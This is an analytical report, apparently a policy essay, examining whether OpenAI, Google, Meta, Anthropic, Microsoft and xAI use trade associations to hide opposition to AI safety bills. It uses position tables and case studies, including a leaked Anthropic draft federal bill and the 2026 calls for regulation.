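| OpenAI | SB 1047: silent, then opposed. SB 53: none that names the bill. Preemption: supported. SB 3444 and SB 315: supported | Asked EU officials for lighter rules. Wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers against four-monthly evaluations | TechNet opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 unless amended\* and criticised SB 315's audits\* |
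| Google | SB 1047: opposed. Preemption: wanted federal leadership. Massachusetts: opposed | Lobbied against the EU AI Act's safety rules. Lobbied in New York on bills like the RAISE Act, with unknown requests | TechNet as above. CCIA opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315, and SB 53 unless amended. Tech:NYC opposed the RAISE Act |
| Meta | SB 1047: opposed. SB 53: positive after the legislature passed it. Preemption: supported | Asked EU institutions for lighter rules. Lobbied in New York, with unknown requests | TechNet, CCIA and Tech:NYC as above. The AI Alliance opposed the RAISE Act |
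| Anthropic | SB 1047: support if amended, then cautious approval. SB 53: supported. Preemption and SB 3444: opposed. SB 315 and Massachusetts: supported | Spent $200,000 on SB 53, with unknown requests. Recommended changes to SB 315 | TechNet as above |
| Microsoft | SB 1047: neutral. Preemption: warned against conflicting state laws | Lobbied against the EU AI Act's safety rules | Tech:NYC opposed the RAISE Act |
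| xAI | SB 1047: Musk supported it | None known | None known |

The entries for Microsoft and xAI are short, possibly because the two companies have lobbied less on these laws or have received less attention from journalists and trackers.

### How coding changes the record

Such a record depends on what its compilers count as a position, which matters most for OpenAI and SB 53. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on the bill, while the other tracker lists it as an opponent. Both rely on the same letter from OpenAI to Newsom. The Institute files the letter under preemption because OpenAI argued in it against separate state rules in general. The other tracker counts it as opposition because OpenAI sent it while SB 53 was the state's main AI safety bill.

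The second reading seems closer to what OpenAI wanted, since its letter asked the governor not to add state requirements and the bill would add them. But the first reading accurately describes what OpenAI signed. By not naming a bill, a company can argue against it without saying on record that it opposes it.

Trackers also have to decide whether to include the positions of a company's associations. The Institute mentions TechNet's opposition to SB 53 in its entry for Google but not in those for OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, although all four were TechNet members a year earlier. It says that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", which attributes the associations' position to Meta. For Google, it says only that a group with ties to the company opposed the bill.

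The table below applies three rules to the same four companies and the same bill. The last column assumes that all four were still members of TechNet in September 2025.

| Company | Count only statements that name SB 53 | Also count general statements on state AI laws | Also count TechNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No stance | Opposed | Opposed |
| Google | No stance | Leaning against | Opposed unless amended |
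| Meta | Positive, after the legislature passed it | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Conflicting |

Under the first rule, no company opposed SB 53, and under the third, none clearly supported it. Each of the three rules is defensible, but a tracker that applies the third to Google and the first to Anthropic will make the two companies look further apart than they were. Treating an association's position as its members' own also makes it impossible to measure any gap between the two.

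Trackers and reporters also lose detail when they simplify positions. KQED lists TechNet among the opponents of SB 53, while the committee lists it as opposed unless amended. The Institute reads Anthropic's remark that frontier AI safety is "best addressed at the federal level" as a departure from the company's earlier opposition to preemption, but a company can consistently prefer a federal law and object to cancelling state laws before there is one.

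Meta praised SB 53 after the legislature had passed it, too late to win votes there. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, while most of the associations on the committee's list were asking legislators to change it or vote it down. Listing both companies as supporters without dates would be accurate, but it would hide that Anthropic took the greater political risk.

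## Does the AI record fit reputational buffering?

The record fits buffering best on two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Several developers said little in public about them while associations linked to those developers objected. But the same companies have defended other unpopular positions under their own names, so the record doesn't fit a general habit of hiding behind associations.

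The table gives a rough judgement on the most suspicious case for each company, and the evidence most likely to change it.

| Company | Most suspicious case | Was it buffering? | Is it a habit? | Most useful missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Possible, but less likely than not | Unlikely | What it told TechNet and Senator Wiener's office |
| Meta | RAISE Act | About as likely as not | Unlikely | What it asked of New York legislators and of its associations |
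| Google | RAISE Act | Possible, but less likely than not | Unlikely | The same as for Meta |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Whether it was still in TechNet, and what it said there |
| Microsoft | RAISE Act | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Its own position on the state bills since 2024 |
| xAI | None | No known association to hide behind | Too little evidence | Its memberships |

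### Who would punish an AI company for its lobbying?

Hiding a position only helps a company if someone would punish it for holding that position. The laws are popular. New York polls showed strong support for the RAISE Act, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that SB 1047 had wide public support across party lines. After the November 2026 midterms, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported the view that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI".

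But people can support a law without cancelling a subscription over it. Still, someone annoyed with OpenAI can try Claude or Gemini within minutes, whereas the passengers in Toenshoff's experiment had to choose between a flight and a slow train. The opposing airline in that experiment also lost most when a rival publicly took the popular side, as Anthropic has done on several state bills. OpenAI could have more to lose from open opposition than an airline would. This is an inference from an experiment about air travel, though, and chatbot users may care less about lobbying or never hear of it.

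Meta is better protected because people who leave Instagram or WhatsApp also leave their friends behind. In that respect, it resembles the local electricity supplier whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. Business customers are harder to predict, since some may dislike safety laws too.

Employees may matter more than customers, because AI developers compete for a small number of researchers. In 2025, after the policy researcher Miles Brundage criticised OpenAI's lobbying, an OpenAI employee wrote in a private post, "I am concerned about the vibes of what we've been putting out". In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. These are signs that staff could punish a company, but they are weak evidence that anyone would resign over a trade association's letter.

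Companies also face hostility for *supporting* safety laws. In a post translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that an investor made extreme threats to get the company to oppose SB 1047 outright. He also attributes some of the US government's hostility towards Anthropic to its advocacy. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

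This makes silence harder to interpret than it was in Toenshoff's climate data. A developer that says nothing about a safety bill may not want the public to know that it opposes the bill, or may not want investors and the White House to know that it doesn't.

Critics also have bigger complaints about these companies than their lobbying. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announces a suit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and another developer from building advanced systems that could spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. The defendants include both developers that have backed state safety laws and developers that have fought them. If the public doesn't distinguish between them either, a company would gain little by hiding its position on one bill.

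### OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct on SB 53 fits buffering in several ways. Opponents of SB 1047 campaigned loudly in 2024. A year later, Transformer was told, they complained about SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. TechNet and two other associations put similar complaints on the public record, while OpenAI registered no position.

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat AI developers as complying with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter didn't name SB 53, but under this proposal OpenAI could have satisfied the bill without doing anything extra for California. The request amounted to a major amendment, yet OpenAI wasn't on the committee's list of opponents.

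Saving money is a poor explanation for this, because OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year, and a company can register a position with one letter.

But OpenAI's silence may have been part of a bargain. In 凤凰网's translation, Amodei says Wiener had to compromise on SB 53 so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. He doesn't name the company. If it was OpenAI, it stayed off the list of opponents in return for a weaker bill. That would not be reputational buffering unless OpenAI also encouraged TechNet to keep objecting. Amodei has an interest in this account because it makes Anthropic's support for a modest bill look realistic, but it is a plausible description of how a controversial bill gets through a legislature.

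The rest of OpenAI's record is evidence against a habit of leaving unpopular positions to trade associations. It openly opposed SB 1047 and openly supported the Illinois liability shield, a position that a company worried about blame should have left to an association. It also argued in its own name against the Massachusetts proposal, which *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes as potentially the most stringent state-level safeguards in the country.

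These cases don't rule out buffering on SB 53. Companies have more reason to speak openly when the stakes are high, and SB 53 required much less than SB 1047 or the Massachusetts proposal. Most large developers already published, though inconsistently, the kind of safety policies and reports it required. OpenAI might have judged that openly opposing such a mild bill wasn't worth the bad publicity. It might equally have thought the bill too mild to oppose at all, or have accepted it to avoid a stricter one.

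### Meta and Google

Meta stayed quiet on SB 53 until the legislature passed it, then praised it. The theory predicts this behavior from a company that wants credit for a popular position without the burden of helping it win. But this is only one case, and Meta may simply have liked the final version better.

The RAISE Act looks more like reputational buffering. Three associations linked to Meta opposed the bill, while Meta lobbied on bills of this kind without making a comparable public case. Meta evidently cared about such bills, and a company already paying lobbyists to work on a subject saves almost nothing by not issuing a statement.

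Meta probably agreed with at least part of what the associations said, because their warnings about open-source models matched Meta's own request for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. This match is good evidence for the first condition of buffering, that the company favours the association's position.

The evidence on motive is much weaker. Meta had openly opposed SB 1047 and supported a ban on state AI laws. In August 2025 it launched Meta California, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer describes the committee's mission as discouraging AI regulation. A company that puts its name on such a committee doesn't seem very worried about being known as an opponent of regulation. Meta may have stayed quiet in New York because it thought local groups would persuade legislators more easily, rather than to protect its reputation.

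Google's record in New York looks similar. Two associations linked to the company opposed the RAISE Act, while its parent, Alphabet, lobbied on such bills without making its requests public. But nothing in the associations' letters matches a known Google request as closely as the open-source argument matches Meta's. Google was also willing to accept blame before and after the RAISE Act, when it opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts proposal under its own name.

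There is much less evidence about Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft told a reporter it was neutral on SB 1047 but would prefer a national law, a cautious answer that still showed which way the company leaned. xAI has no known association that could take the blame, and its founder, Elon Musk, has spoken for it on X.

### Do they want federal rules or fewer rules?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all said they prefer national rules to a patchwork of state ones. That would be an innocent reason to oppose state bills if their requests to the federal government are consistent with it.

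Meta did worst on this test in 2025. It supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws when no national safety law existed to replace them, and Transformer describes it as the main frontier company that hadn't signed the European code of practice.

OpenAI supported preemption that year too. Brundage called it "very disingenuous" for the company to act as though it wanted federal leadership, since it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that OpenAI just wanted fewer bills. Lehane's letter partly supports Brundage, because the federal alternative Lehane offered was an agreement with an agency, not a law. But the other alternative, the European code, obliges developers to write safety frameworks, so OpenAI wasn't asking to be free of all rules.

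OpenAI's position has since become more credible. It testified in favor of annual outside audits in Illinois in 2026 and recommended similar audits to Massachusetts. If it only wanted fewer bills, it could have opposed audits in both states.

Google's and Microsoft's general calls for national rules give little idea of how strict they want those rules to be.

Anthropic has taken the most specific positions. It opposed the ten-year ban and published a framework for federal law in June 2026. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company also told Congress not to block state rules before passing a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

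By then, companies had a new reason to want federal rules. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives told Politico this improvised approach was more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. A company can sincerely want a federal law because it expects the law to protect it from the government.

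A specific proposal in Congress now offers a test of these preferences. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, which requires outside evaluators. TechNet and its members no longer need to wait for details before taking a position.

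A company that fails this test isn't necessarily buffering. Meta and OpenAI supported preemption openly, so people who dislike that position can already blame them for it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most to lose from appearing to oppose safety laws, because its reputation depends on taking AI risks seriously. It also belonged, at least in 2024, to an association that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Judged only by motive and membership, Anthropic would be among the developers most likely to use reputational buffering.

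Anthropic's conduct is evidence against reputational buffering. It openly disagreed with TechNet by endorsing SB 53 before the final vote. Amodei's post says that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that after the law passed it worked for stronger bills in five other states, including Florida, Utah and Massachusetts.

Amodei was defending his company, so his account calls for some caution, and the lobbying records don't show what Anthropic asked for. But it would have been strange for Anthropic to secretly encourage TechNet's opposition to a bill that its own endorsement helped pass.

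In early September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large Washington trade association, sent Congress a letter asking it to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence legislation. The bills would, among other things, let Congress review sales of advanced chips to hostile countries and make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Anthropic supported all three. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic was leaving ITI over the letter.

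An ITI spokesperson replied that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its members. A company using ITI as a buffer would have valued that position and stayed. The departure is also awkward for the remaining members, including OpenAI and Google, because ITI has now told reporters that its membership is "aligned". Either company can still say it disagrees, but its silence now suggests agreement more strongly.

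Anthropic's departure is good evidence that it doesn't use ITI to hide opposition to chip controls, but weaker evidence that it left on principle. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that US developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Restricting chip exports would hold those competitors back, so Anthropic stood to benefit commercially from a policy it also believed in.

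It also raises the awkward question of why Anthropic stayed in TechNet, if it was still a member when the association fought SB 53 and criticised the Illinois audits. One innocent explanation is that TechNet asked for amendments to SB 53, whereas ITI wanted to remove the chip bills entirely. Another is that TechNet was useful for other things. In April 2026, it and other associations filed a court brief in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which was unrelated to state safety laws. That brief came too late to explain a decision to stay in 2025, but a company that expects to need allies in court has a reason to remain a member.

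None of these reasons would remove Anthropic's share of responsibility for what its dues paid for. If it was a member in 2025, it helped fund lobbying against a bill it had endorsed, even though it wasn't using the association to avoid blame.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked, confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, giving outsiders a rare look at one developer's private lobbying. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a critical article by Transformer's editor, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports the threshold for blocking a model. The table below compares the draft with Anthropic's public statements before and after the leak, drawing partly on Amodei's post.

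| Subject | Public position by mid-2026 | Leaked draft | Public position after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress shouldn't override them without a rigorous federal law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | The draft went too far, and federal rules should mainly be a minimum |
| Outside testing | Mandatory tests and audits | Mandatory, but evaluators certify themselves and the government can't set standards for them | Mandatory, with evaluators who have access similar to employees' |
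| Blocking a model | Testing should be able to stop a release | The Commerce Department must convince a court of an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Supports blocking on safety grounds, but defends making the government justify it |

The gap is widest on state laws. Anthropic had told Congress to override them only in exchange for a strong federal law, and critics argue that the draft was weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, pointed out that a court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it unblocked. Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder than it is now to get a court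 order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

Anthropic at first stood by the text. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within days, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement, in which he said that any override should be narrow, even "scalpel-like", and that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. He also said that the damage threshold came from California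 law.

Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes. He said he hadn't read the draft because it was only meant to turn part of the June framework into legal language, not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He insists that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public.

The draft contradicts him on state laws. This could have been carelessness, or it could show what the company was willing to accept. Carelessness is believable in a text that only a few offices were supposed to see, and Hashim finds that the draft mostly treated state laws as the FRONTIER Act does. But Anthropic changed its mind only after the leak, and it would have had much less reason to do so if the draft had stayed confidential.

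Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree on the merits about how the government should block a model. Amodei argues that an agency with unlimited discretion can become lax because nobody makes it explain its decisions, while having to persuade a court makes an agency more rigorous. Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. The company had recently been the target of export controls, which gave it a selfish reason to want limits on the government's power, but also some experience of how the government might misuse that power.

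The most important fact for the question of buffering is that Anthropic took the draft to Congress itself rather than through an association. The draft's position on state laws was closer to TechNet's than Anthropic's public statements were, which slightly raises the chance that the company was less unhappy with TechNet than it appeared. But Anthropic still asked for a measure on outside evaluators that TechNet had resisted in Illinois.

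The case resembles OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels in 2022, when the company asked officials directly for lighter rules than its public speeches suggested. In both cases, private requests differed from public statements, but neither case shows a company using an association to create that difference.

The leak also provides some evidence about who can punish unpopular lobbying. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic, long associated with safety, as suddenly on the defensive. Policy experts and advocates led the criticism, and the company changed its position within days. For a developer known for safety, the few people who read draft bills may be more able to punish unpopular lobbying than the millions who use chatbots.

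### Personal donations

Executives can also separate their company's brand from a political position by donating their own money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked the sponsor of the RAISE Act. OpenAI can say this was his personal decision, just as it could say TechNet's letter wasn't its own.

The donation protects OpenAI from blame less than an association would, because it came from one famous person and journalists routinely mention his employer. It also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted him to give. Meta, by comparison, used its own name, and Amodei says Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future.

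### The calls for regulation in 2026

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen responded with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, which accuses the signatories of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the group called the hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting".

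The accusation fits OpenAI and Google, which were opposing the Massachusetts proposal at about that time, better than Anthropic, which was supporting it. It is an accusation of hypocrisy, which can be true whether a company lobbies in its own name or through an association. Amodei has since complained that safety advocates misjudge what can pass and are too quick to attribute disagreements to Anthropic's commercial interests, though he concedes that the company isn't free of bias.

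In September, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all called for more government oversight. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe what it says about the danger.

It isn't clear that these calls changed what the associations do. ITI's letter against the chip bills, OpenAI's letters to Massachusetts lawmakers and The Information's report of the split over that state's proposal all came shortly before the calls, so they can't show whether anyone changed course afterward. A company that uses associations to protect its reputation could also safely call for oversight in general terms, because doing so doesn't commit it to any bill.

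Amodei went further at the end of November. He published an essay setting out five principles for legislation, then promised to support state and federal bills that match them. The Massachusetts proposal gives the other companies a chance to be equally specific. The state Senate has passed it as part of a larger economic bill, but the House version doesn't include it. In early December negotiators still hadn't agreed, and the bill will die unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).
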